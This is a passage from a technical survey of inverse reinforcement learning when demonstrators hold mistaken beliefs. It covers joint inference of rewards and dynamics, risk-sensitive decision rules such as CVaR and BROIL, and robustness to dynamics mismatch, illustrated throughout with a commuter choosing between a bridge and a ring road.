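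The test was a simulated navigation task on a satellite image. A move succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent of the time in forest, and the algorithm had to learn these probabilities along with the reward. SERD estimated the dynamics and the policy more accurately than maximum causal entropy IRL with separately fitted dynamics, especially when there were few demonstrations. It also did better when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image. The simulated demonstrator knew the true probabilities, so the experiment shows the benefit of trusting an accurate demonstrator but doesn't show that SERD can detect a mistaken one.

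### Using known rewards or known beliefs

An analyst who already knows the reward can infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was uncontroversially 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

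Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start with tasks whose rewards are known. They fit the subjective dynamics that make a person's actions in those tasks most probable, then hold those dynamics fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

A single known task is not enough to infer the person's beliefs about the dynamics, because if the person always heads for the same target, a model in which every action leads straight there fits any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried restricting the subjective dynamics to outcomes that some action could produce, so that a person might confuse left with right but could not expect to teleport.

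Knowing part of the reward would be enough to tell whether the commuter has r = 2 and a believed chance of 0.5, or r = 4 and a believed chance of 0.25. If the employer pays a bonus worth 2 for arriving early on Fridays, the first commuter takes the bridge on 88 per cent of Fridays, since 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2. The second takes it on 82 per cent, since 0.25 × (4 + 2) = 1.5.

In a simulated grid with a misinformed demonstrator, standard IRL failed to learn the reward, while IRL using a learned model of the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics recovered it accurately. A variant of SERD that estimated the reward and the beliefs jointly did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can also run without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

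They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The subjective dynamics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real one. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where a player was trying to go under those dynamics and chose the action that would get there in the real game. This help significantly increased the players' rate of successful landings. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

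This is good evidence that the fitted dynamics are useful, and weaker evidence that they are what the players believed. A player with slow reactions would also look like someone who thinks the game is slow. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. In both cases the assistant still helps, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the player holds a false belief.

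The analyst can also separate reward from belief by knowing the beliefs in some situations. Suppose the radio sometimes announces that the bridge is clear, and the commuter trusts it. On those mornings the believed chance is 1, so the commuter takes the bridge 88 per cent of the time if r = 2 and 98 per cent of the time if r = 4. Once the analyst knows r, they can infer the commuter's belief on other mornings from how often the commuter takes the bridge.

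*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews several conditions of this type that economists have worked out. An, Hu and Xiao proved that subjective beliefs are identifiable in problems with a fixed end date if payoffs and transition probabilities stay the same over time. For problems without an end date, they required the demonstrator to have accurate beliefs about at least one part of the state. In one application the review describes, researchers found significant evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs. When they assumed accurate beliefs instead, the estimated effect of competition shrank substantially.

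### Agents that cannot see the whole situation

People and animals are often unsure what state the world is in and how it changes. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) models an agent that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. The agent keeps track of the probability that each box contains food, and acts nearly optimally given these probabilities. But it may be wrong about how quickly food appears and disappears, or how reliable the lights are.

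The analyst sees the lights, the agent's actions and the food it obtains, but not the agent's own probability estimates. The algorithm starts with a guess about both the agent's assumptions about the task and the agent's costs of moving and opening a box. It then alternates between using the guess to infer the agent's probability estimates at each moment and adjusting the guess to make the recorded actions more likely. Wu and colleagues kept this manageable by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about a few numbers.

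The test used 5,000 time steps from a simulated agent with mistaken assumptions. At the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step, but the agent assumed 0.20. The estimates were close to the agent's real assumptions and costs, but the errors reflected the confound between the two. The estimated agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, but its higher cost of opening a box compensated for this, so the two agents behaved almost identically. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* later extended the approach to continuous tasks by training a family of optimal agents in advance, and also tested it on simulated behaviour.

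### Bayesian theory of mind

Cognitive scientists have developed a closely related idea to explain how people understand each other. In Bayesian theory of mind, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out in 2011, an observer infers a person's goal and beliefs jointly by asking which combination would make the person's actions reasonable. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes the posterior over a goal g and a history of beliefs b as

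P(g, b | actions) ∝ Σ_s P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

In one model, a person's actions depend on their beliefs and goal, the actions change the world, and the beliefs respond to the world. The model also assumes that the person knows the true state, so only the observer is uncertain. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) drops this assumption and lists the beliefs that a person might start with, such as thinking that a key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2. The list contains every way to divide a fixed number of equal units of probability among the possible states. Three units give 10 possible beliefs for 3 states but 171,700 for 100 states, so exact inference of this kind is feasible only for small problems.

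A full posterior shows the confound but does not remove it. Suppose r is either 2 or 4, the believed chance is either 0.25 or 0.5, and the analyst starts with equal probability on all four combinations. After the demonstrator takes the bridge on 73 of 100 mornings, the posterior is as follows.

| Value of a fast crossing | Believed chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 48% |
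| 4 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

More mornings with the same share would rule out the first and last rows and leave the middle two at 50 per cent each, because the split between them depends on the analyst's prior about the commuter's beliefs. If the analyst had started out 80 per cent sure that the commuter's belief was accurate, the posterior for r = 2 would settle at 80 per cent.

### A prior about how accurate the demonstrator is

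Wei and colleagues made that prior the centre of their method, BM-IRL (Bayesian model-based IRL). It estimates reward parameters θ₁ and subjective dynamics P̂ with parameters θ₂. The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy π̂, with β = 1, for that reward in those dynamics. The joint posterior is

P(θ₁, θ₂ | D) ∝ P(θ₁, θ₂) Π π̂(a | s; θ₁, θ₂)

with the product taken over the recorded choices. The prior is

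P(θ₁, θ₂) ∝ exp( λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) )

with the sum taken over the recorded transitions. It favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely, and λ says how strongly. Because it uses the data, it is not a prior in the strict sense. It works more like extra evidence, as if the demonstrator had learned the dynamics from λ copies of the log. With λ = 0.1, for example, 73 recorded crossings constrain the commuter's beliefs about as much as 7 crossings would.

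Taking logarithms and averaging over the log gives the quantity to maximise:

average of [ log π̂(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a) ]

Suppose the analyst knows that a fast crossing is worth 2. The commuter takes the bridge on 62 mornings out of 100, and 31 of those crossings are fast. These choices suggest the commuter believes the chance of a fast crossing is about 0.25, while the recorded crossings suggest it is 0.5. The estimate of the commuter's belief depends on λ, the weight given to the recorded crossings relative to the choices. It is 0.31 with λ = 0.1, 0.43 with λ = 1 and 0.49 with λ = 10.

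In larger problems, the algorithm climbs the gradient of this quantity. For the choices, the gradient is

∇ log π̂(a | s) = ∇Q(s, a) − E_b[ ∇Q(s, b) ]

where b is an action drawn from the current policy. Training therefore raises the Q-value of what the demonstrator did, relative to what the policy would do. There are two ways to raise a Q-value:

∇θ₁ Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

∇θ₂ Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Σ_s′ V(s′) ∇P̂(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

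Both averages are over simulated trajectories that start with action a in state s and then follow the policy in P̂. The first gradient raises the reward along those trajectories. The second makes the subjective dynamics more optimistic by shifting probability towards next states with high values. Without the prior, the algorithm would have no basis for deciding whether to change the reward or the dynamics.

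The method returns only a MAP estimate of the reward and beliefs, not a full posterior. Wei and colleagues say that standard approximate methods could produce the posterior with little change to the approach.

### Why trusting the demonstrator leads to worst-case planning

Using a large λ amounts to assuming that the demonstrator knows the environment very well. Wei and colleagues show that this assumption makes the learned policy cautious, even though the method has no explicit penalty for uncertainty.

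1. Under maximum causal entropy, log π̂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the average of V(s′) under P̂.

2. Add these terms along the demonstrator's real trajectories, discounting later steps. Each step adds the value the demonstrator expected to reach next, and the following step subtracts the value of the state the demonstrator really reached. The total is

   E_demo[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ] + T

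   where T is the discounted sum of the differences between expected and real next-state values.

3. A large λ forces P̂ to match the real transitions wherever there is enough data. Expected and real values then nearly agree along the demonstrator's trajectories, so T is close to zero.

4. What remains is the reward the demonstrator really earned minus V(s₀), the best total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy could achieve in P̂. Maximising this over P̂ means making V(s₀) as small as possible. The recorded transitions are fixed, so the only way to do that is to make unrecorded actions lead to bad outcomes.

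A demonstrator who knew of something better would have done it, so the alternatives must be worse. The inferred reward is the one under which the demonstrator does as well as possible compared with the best policy in this unfavourable environment.

In the ferry example, the two-stage method relied on a wrongly fitted model of the ferry and estimated the value of early arrival at −0.83, which implies that the commuter dislikes being early. Joint estimation can change the ferry model instead of the reward. In the best fit, the ferry always breaks down, and the estimated value of early arrival returns to 2.

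The MAP estimate goes all the way to 0 because it is a single best fit. A commuter who thought the ferry arrived early 40 per cent of the time would still have an 86 per cent chance of taking no ferry trips in 100 mornings, so the log hardly distinguishes a believed chance of 0.4 from 0. An estimate of 0 is reasonably cautious as a guide to action, but much too confident as a description of what the commuter thinks.

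Wei and colleagues developed a second algorithm, RM-IRL (robust model-based IRL), for large λ. BM-IRL simulates what would follow the demonstrator's actions and what would follow the policy's, and adjusts the reward and dynamics to favour the demonstrator's. RM-IRL uses the demonstrator's recorded trajectories directly, and adjusts the dynamics only to fit the data and to lower the value of what the policy does. This takes less computation and makes the worst-case planning explicit.

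Unlike the pessimistic methods of the previous section, neither algorithm needs a measure of the model's uncertainty. Both still have a setting for caution, the weight on making the policy's outcomes worse relative to fitting the data. Wei and colleagues used a ratio of 1 to 100, and found that when the weight was too small, the policy severely exploited the model's errors.

### What the performance bound assumes

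Wei and colleagues also bound the difference in return J between the learned policy and the demonstrator in the real environment:

|J(π̂) − J(π)| ≤ ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(2 ε_P)

Here ε_π is the average of −log π̂(a | s) over the demonstrator's actions, ε_P is the average KL divergence between the true and estimated dynamics over the states and actions the demonstrator visits, and R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight on policy errors by 10 and the weight on dynamics errors by 110. Wei and colleagues conclude that methods like SERD, which have no separate term to keep the dynamics accurate, should not be expected to perform well in general.

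The constant C limits how much more often the learned policy visits any state-action pair than the demonstrator does. For a policy that took the ferry every morning, C would be about 80,000, and the bound would be useless. The theorem therefore assumes that the policy stays near the demonstrator's behaviour, which the worst-case planning is meant to achieve.

The bound is also loose for noisy demonstrators. Even a perfect copy of a commuter who takes the bridge 73 per cent of the time has an ε_π of 0.58. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a gap of 5.8 when the real gap is zero. Finally, J uses the estimated reward, so the theorem cannot show that this reward is the demonstrator's own.

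### Tests in a small grid and on simulated robots

The first experiment used a 5-by-5 grid in which the demonstrator travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. Each method received 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The reward was a probability distribution over the squares, and the true reward placed all the probability on the goal. The table shows how much probability each method placed in the right area.

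| Method | On the goal | On the goal and the two squares next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With λ = 0.001, which is roughly equivalent to SERD, the learned dynamics contained many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. The algorithm had attributed the demonstrator's progress partly to optimistic beliefs. The two-stage method also produced impossible moves, but in random directions. Higher values of λ reduced the number of impossible moves, although raising λ from 0.5 to 10 made almost no difference to the reward. The demonstrator in this experiment had accurate beliefs, so a prior that favours accuracy was bound to help.

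The second experiment used the hopper, half-cheetah and walker robots from the previous section, each with medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data. Wei and colleagues used 10 expert trajectories and trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds. One of their two algorithms had the best average score in six of the nine settings, and in two others they were very close to the best. In the remaining setting, the half-cheetah with medium-replay data, Offline ML-IRL, which uses an explicit penalty, did significantly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that this dataset covers so little of the expert's behaviour that worst-case training became too conservative.

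BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings, but its training was less stable, with performance alternating between near-optimal and mediocre. The comparison with other methods is limited because Wei and colleagues took those methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, and because counting the better of two new algorithms gives the new approach an advantage. As in the earlier robot tests, the scores measure only the policy, not the estimated reward or beliefs.

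### Robustness and mistaken beliefs need different assumptions

BM-IRL uses one set of dynamics, P̂, both to represent what the demonstrator believes and as the simulator for training the learned policy. This works if the demonstrator is well informed, because their beliefs then match the real environment.

Suppose instead that the commuter has r = 4 and wrongly believes that the bridge is fast a quarter of the time. If r can take any value, some r will explain the choices perfectly whatever chance the commuter is assumed to believe, so the estimate depends only on the prior, which is highest at the recorded frequency of 0.5. The method therefore returns r = 2 for every λ above 0, and lowering λ to allow for mistakes does not change this single best estimate.

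A full posterior would at least show the uncertainty. Suppose half of the 73 recorded crossings were fast, the product of r and the believed chance is known to be 1, and the analyst otherwise has no preference between believed chances. With λ = 1, the 95 per cent interval for the value of a fast crossing runs from about 1.6 to 2.6 and misses the truth. With λ = 0.1, which allows more for mistakes, the interval runs from about 1.25 to 5, so it includes the truth but is much less informative.

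Even if a machine correctly inferred the commuter's beliefs, a policy trained in those subjective dynamics would repeat the commuter's mistake. To help, the machine needs to combine the commuter's reward with its own best model of the environment, so it has to keep SERD's three unknowns separate. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

A method can be robust without trusting the demonstrator. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) specifies a range of dynamics around those that produced the data, and looks for a policy that imitates the expert well under the worst of them. If the range allows probabilities to differ by 0.1, the bridge could be fast anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the time. The analyst chooses the size of the range, which isn't an estimate of what the expert believes. However, the method minimises the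 difference from the expert's actions, so it would also copy the expert's mistaken choices.

### Work since 2024 on separating goals from beliefs

The clearest theoretical progress uses a different kind of data. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short recordings of behaviour and says which is better. They assume that the person scores a recording by

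Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

where the sum is the reward collected during the recording and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the final state. V may be wrong.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. One recording ends with the robot at the left edge of a grid, far from the treasure. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will like this recording. A model that assumes correct beliefs would infer that the person values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's model represents the mistake in the value function V and keeps the reward r unchanged.

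They prove that if a pair of r and V explains all such comparisons, r ranks every possible future as the person would, provided two conditions hold. First, some reward must express the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must judge a recording by imagining how it would continue. The policy and dynamics the person imagines may be false, but under them the starting point must have no effect on the long-run average. In simulations, their algorithm recovered the reward from people with false beliefs.

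The commuter example shows why comparisons help. An analyst could ask the commuter which of two completed trips they prefer, one over a clear bridge or one by the ring road. Both outcomes are known, so the answer depends only on r and not on the commuter's beliefs about traffic. A log of the commuter's morning choices contains no such comparisons. The result can therefore guide data collection, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only recorded behaviour.

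Feedback can also depend on false beliefs about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. For each observation, the model includes a probability distribution over what the person thinks happened. An analyst who knows this distribution can interpret the feedback as a judgement about the behaviour the person imagined, but the model takes the distribution as given.

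Economists have made some progress using choices alone. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (November 2026) studies people who decide how much attention to pay before choosing. In its simplest case, the analyst can identify part of the payoffs without knowing people's initial beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. For another part, the analyst can identify only certain features without knowing the beliefs. Once all the payoffs are known, the analyst can identify the beliefs from the choices.

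Offline IRL has not yet solved the problem of mistaken demonstrators. *MA-UITD* (October 2026) infers the rewards of several interacting agents from fixed recordings. It first uses the agents' observed behaviour to estimate what they expect, then infers rewards given those expectations. It leaves the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

Most of these methods also assume that beliefs stay fixed, which is doubtful when people are still learning. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analysed 144 recordings of people thinking aloud while they played unfamiliar games. Players settled on 15 false conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11 of them. They said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, without offering an explanation. They made far more failed attempts to reach a goal (1,002) and recovered from 916 of them. What people say aloud may not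 capture every change of mind, but in this setting a fixed false belief would be a poor model of most errors.

The analyst's task can be easier if the demonstrator learns and the log is long enough. Suppose the commuter with r = 4 at first believes the bridge is fast a quarter of the time, and gradually learns that it is fast half the time. The share of mornings on which the commuter takes the bridge rises from 73 to 88 per cent. An analyst who assumes fixed beliefs would think the commuter's tastes had changed. One who assumes the beliefs end up accurate can work out r = 4 from the later mornings, then use the earlier ones to recover the original mistake. This wouldn't work for the ferry, because a commuter who never takes it wouldn't find out about the repair.

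## How should a machine act when it is unsure of the reward?

A navigation system has to send the commuter over the bridge or along the ring road, even if it is still uncertain about the reward. After the commuter took the bridge on eight of ten mornings, the Bayesian analysis gave a fast crossing a value of 2 with probability 0.856, 0 with probability 0.142 and −2 with probability 0.002. The bridge is fast half the time, so it is worth 1, 0 or −1 on average, respectively. The ring road is always worth 0. The road the system should choose depends on how it turns these probabilities into a decision.

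### Decision rules that disagree

Let J(π, r) be the expected return of policy π if the reward is r. The main rules choose π as follows:

Most probable reward: max_π J(π, r_MAP)

Posterior mean: max_π E[ J(π, r) ]

Worst case: max_π min_r J(π, r)

Conditional value at risk: max_π CVaR_q[ J(π, r) ]

Blend: max_π λ E[ J(π, r) ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_q[ J(π, r) ]

CVaR_q is the average return over the worst fraction q of the posterior. For the bridge, the worst 10 per cent includes 0.2 percentage points where it is worth −1 and 9.8 where it is worth 0, so the average is −0.02. The worst 20 per cent also includes 5.6 points where it is worth 1, which raises the average to 0.27.

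| Rule | Value of the bridge | Road chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | 1 | Bridge |
| Posterior mean | 0.854 | Bridge |
| Equal blend of mean and 10% CVaR | 0.42 | Bridge |
| 20% CVaR | 0.27 | Bridge |
| 10% CVaR | −0.02 | Ring road |
| Worst case | −1 | Ring road |

The CVaR rule switches roads at a fraction of 14.6 per cent, and the commuter's log contains no evidence about which fraction to use. The choice depends on how much risk the commuter, or whoever sets up the system, will accept. Blending CVaR with the mean makes the decision less sensitive to the fraction here. A weight of just 2.5 per cent on the mean makes 10% CVaR favour the bridge.

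The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.2 per cent can determine its choice. That hypothesis would still determine the choice after a thousand more bridge trips, unless the analyst removed it from the list. Using the most probable reward has the opposite fault, because it ignores unlikely possibilities however bad they are. Suppose the bridge gains a feature that nobody has driven past before, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the commuter dislikes it enough to reduce the reward by 1,000. The posterior mean falls to about −1.15 and favours the ring road, while the most probable reward still favours the bridge.

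All these rules guard only against uncertainty about the reward. J already averages over good and bad traffic, so a system that maximises CVaR in this sense takes no extra care to avoid jams.

A cautious system can also minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the return a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the same reward. Always taking the bridge has a regret of 1 if the commuter dislikes fast crossings, and always taking the ring road has a regret of 1 if the commuter likes them. Tossing a coin every morning to choose the route minimises the worst case, because it limits the regret to 0.5 either way. This method again ignores that one case is about 400 times as likely as the other.

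### BROIL: choosing a point between the mean and the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed the blended rule, which they called BROIL, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020). They wanted the degree of caution to depend on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern because a mistake would do less harm.

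BROIL takes a set of rewards sampled from the posterior, where reward rᵢ has probability pᵢ. Writing Jᵢ for the policy's return under rᵢ, it maximises

λ Σᵢ pᵢ Jᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − Jᵢ) ]

over both the policy and the number σ. The expression in square brackets, at its maximum over σ, equals CVaR. For the commuter with q = 0.1, the best σ is 0, and the expression gives 0 − 10 × 0.002 = −0.02 as before. Each Jᵢ is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, so the whole problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction, is a more familiar measure, but optimising it is NP-hard and it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are.

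BROIL can also replace Jᵢ with the policy's advantage over the demonstrator under the same reward. The commuter took the bridge on 80 per cent of mornings. Always taking the ring road would do worse than that in the 86 per cent of cases where the commuter likes fast crossings, so the ring road becomes the risky choice. With 10% CVaR, the best policy is to copy the commuter, and with 20% CVaR, it is to take the bridge every morning.

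The first experiment had no demonstrations, only a prior over the costs of maintaining an ageing machine. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, and more so as the machine ages. The policy for the mean reward (λ = 1) never replaced parts, while the policy for the worst 1 per cent (λ = 0) always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate policies had slightly lower expected return than the mean-reward policy but did much better in the tail.

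Randomising between repair and neglect is a form of hedging. Suppose the bridge is worth 2 and the ferry −1 under one reward, and the reverse under another. Always choosing the same one risks −1, while choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of 0.5 under either reward.

In the second experiment, a demonstrator walked through a grid of white and red squares and avoided the red ones. The path did not pass through one corner of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set q to 5 per cent. With λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the version that measures returns relative to the demonstrator's avoided red altogether. The version that uses plain returns took a short cut through a red square. Its worst cases included rewards that penalise every step and make red only slightly worse than white, so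 leaving quickly gave a higher return. The most cautious setting can therefore recommend opposite actions, depending on whether returns are measured on their own or against the demonstrator's.

Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with LPAL, a worst-case method (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) that penalises the largest deviation from the demonstrator's feature totals. LPAL's policy avoided the red squares, but it was optimised to match the demonstrator's totals exactly, so it moved partly at random and did not always leave the grid quickly. BROIL had a higher expected return and a higher CVaR than both LPAL and maximum entropy IRL. This is limited evidence for BROIL, because the comparison used the same posterior and the same two measures that BROIL optimises, and did not test the policies against a true reward.

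### Averaging over every reward that fits

A posterior mean depends on the prior, and an analyst may have no good basis for choosing one. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider an analyst who knows only the demonstrator's behaviour and must choose a policy for a new environment, possibly with a limit on costs. They argue that picking any one reward from the feasible set is too optimistic because the choice is arbitrary. Minimising the worst regret over the set can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average regret.

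The best achievable return does not depend on the policy, so minimising average regret means maximising average return. The machine can do this by planning for the average reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the reward centroid.

To take the average, the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each reward. The usual choice is a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, which provably favours some policies over others, even if the analyst thinks it is neutral. Suppose the rewards for the bridge, the ring road and each of two branches at the end of the ring road are drawn independently from this distribution, with no discounting. The ring road is then the better choice 64 per cent of the time, only because a driver who takes it can pick the better branch, so this prior favours roads that fork.

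Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits the values that rewards give to states and actions, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. Before any demonstrations, every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal, with a similar result for noisy demonstrators. The centroids have short formulas, up to rescaling:

Optimal demonstrator: r(s, a) = 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others

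Maximum causal entropy: r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Boltzmann rationality: r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log max_b π(b | s)

The formula for an optimal demonstrator applies only to visited states. In states missing from the log, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. The other two formulas assume that the demonstrator visits every state. None of the three formulas requires sampling or planning, and little data may be enough. If an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states and reaches each of them in at least 10 per cent of trajectories, 60 trajectories give a 95 per cent chance of recovering the centroid exactly.

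For a Boltzmann-rational commuter who takes the bridge 73 per cent of the time, the centroid reward is 0 for the bridge and −1 for the ring road. Arriving after a fast crossing and arriving after a jam both get 0, so the centroid attributes the preference entirely to the bridge itself and not to speed. If traffic worsens and the bridge is fast only one day in ten, the machine will still take it every morning. But a commuter who values a fast crossing at 4 and a jam at −2 fits the old data equally well, and for that commuter the bridge is now worth −1.4, less than the ring road.

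In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the arrow actions had reversed their directions, the centroid policy also tended to repeat what the demonstrator had done in each state, much like a policy designed to mimic the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This happens because the prior represents ignorance by giving opposite rewards equal weight. Rewards under which people hate jams cancel out rewards under which they enjoy them, even though everyone knows that hating them is more common. The new prior is also neutral only about policies in the original environment, and may favour some policies in the new one. An analyst who knows something about what people like would do better to include that knowledge in the prior.

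### How much did caution help in QVIRL's tests?

The gridworld tests of QVIRL included a true reward, unlike BROIL's experiments. Bajgar and colleagues derived two policies from each method's posterior, one optimised for mean return and one for the 10% CVaR. They scored each policy under the true reward and under the near-exact posterior from ValueWalk. Scores use the same scale as before (random = 0, optimal = 100 under the true reward), but can exceed 100 under the posterior.

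| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With QVIRL, optimising CVaR lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9 and raised the tail by only 0.7, which is well within the margin of error. With the near-exact posterior, it raised the tail by 2.2 without measurably lowering the return under the true reward. The difference probably arises because CVaR depends on the least probable part of the posterior, which an approximation is most likely to get wrong. Bajgar and colleagues also conclude that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean.

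Caution can partly compensate for a bad posterior. AVRIL's CVaR policy scored 59 points more than its mean policy under the true reward, and also did better in the other two columns. It still did much worse than either QVIRL policy, so improving the posterior helped more than acting cautiously on a poor one.

The last row shows the drawback of caution more clearly. The policy that is best for the true reward has a negative return in the worst 10 per cent of the posterior, because it crosses squares that the demonstrator never visited and that might be harmful. With only 25 recorded steps, a cautious machine would therefore rate this policy as too risky.

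### When the demonstrator acted in a different environment

A machine may also have to act in an environment that differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose arriving early is worth 1 and arriving late is worth −1. The demonstrator takes the bridge every morning and arrives early nine times out of ten. The learner has a faster car and would always arrive early by the bridge, while the ring road always makes both of them late. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a policy that visits states as often as the demonstrator did. To match the demonstrator's late arrivals, the learner has to take the ring road on 10 per cent of mornings, which lowers its average reward from 1 to 0.8 a morning.

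Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, analysed this failure with rewards that depend only on the state. They bound the return that the learner loses because of the mismatch:

loss ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch d is the largest total, for any one state and action, of the absolute differences between the two environments' transition probabilities. In the example d is 0.2, because the chances of arriving early and of arriving late each differ by 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 18, and no two policies can differ by more than 20. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight. In their own version of the example, where the reward continues for ever after arrival, the loss grows in proportion to d, but it is 1.8, a tenth of the bound.

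Their remedy trains the learner against an opponent. At each step in the learner's environment, the learner's action takes effect with probability α, and otherwise the opponent picks the action that is worst for the learner. For each candidate reward R, the algorithm solves

max_π min_opp E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the learner's choice. It then adjusts R until the two players together visit states as often as the demonstrator did. In the commuter example with α = 0.9, the opponent takes the ring road on its 10 per cent of mornings. The learner can now take the bridge whenever it has control and still match the demonstrator's record. When training ends the opponent disappears, and so does the loss.

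In general the robust method has a weaker guarantee, because its bound adds a term for the opponent's interference. With the numbers above, this term raises the bound from 18 to 38. The evidence for the robust method therefore comes from the constructed example and the experiments. In grid environments, the standard method's return fell as the demonstrator's transitions became noisier, while the robust method's return stayed close to the best achievable. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one.

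Two features of these tests favoured the robust method. Viano and colleagues created the mismatch by making some moves end in a random state, which resembles an opponent occasionally taking control. Their main comparison also used the best-performing value of α for each setting. They recommend setting 1 − α to half the estimated mismatch, but this requires an estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics. Another approach estimates the dynamics and the reward together, using a prior on the dynamics to produce the caution.

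### A convex method for linear systems

For linear systems, such as simple models of power grids, Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, turn the problem into a convex optimisation, which a standard solver can handle without repeatedly solving the decision problem. The state x changes to Ax + Bu after control u, and the demonstrator is assumed to minimise a sum of costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The demonstrator's controls have the form u = Kx, so each state is a fixed matrix F = A + BK times the one before. Recorded trajectories provide estimates of K and F. With R fixed, the unknown cost matrix Q then satisfies

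P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF

where P gives the total future cost from each state. This equation is linear in P and Q, which is what makes the search convex.

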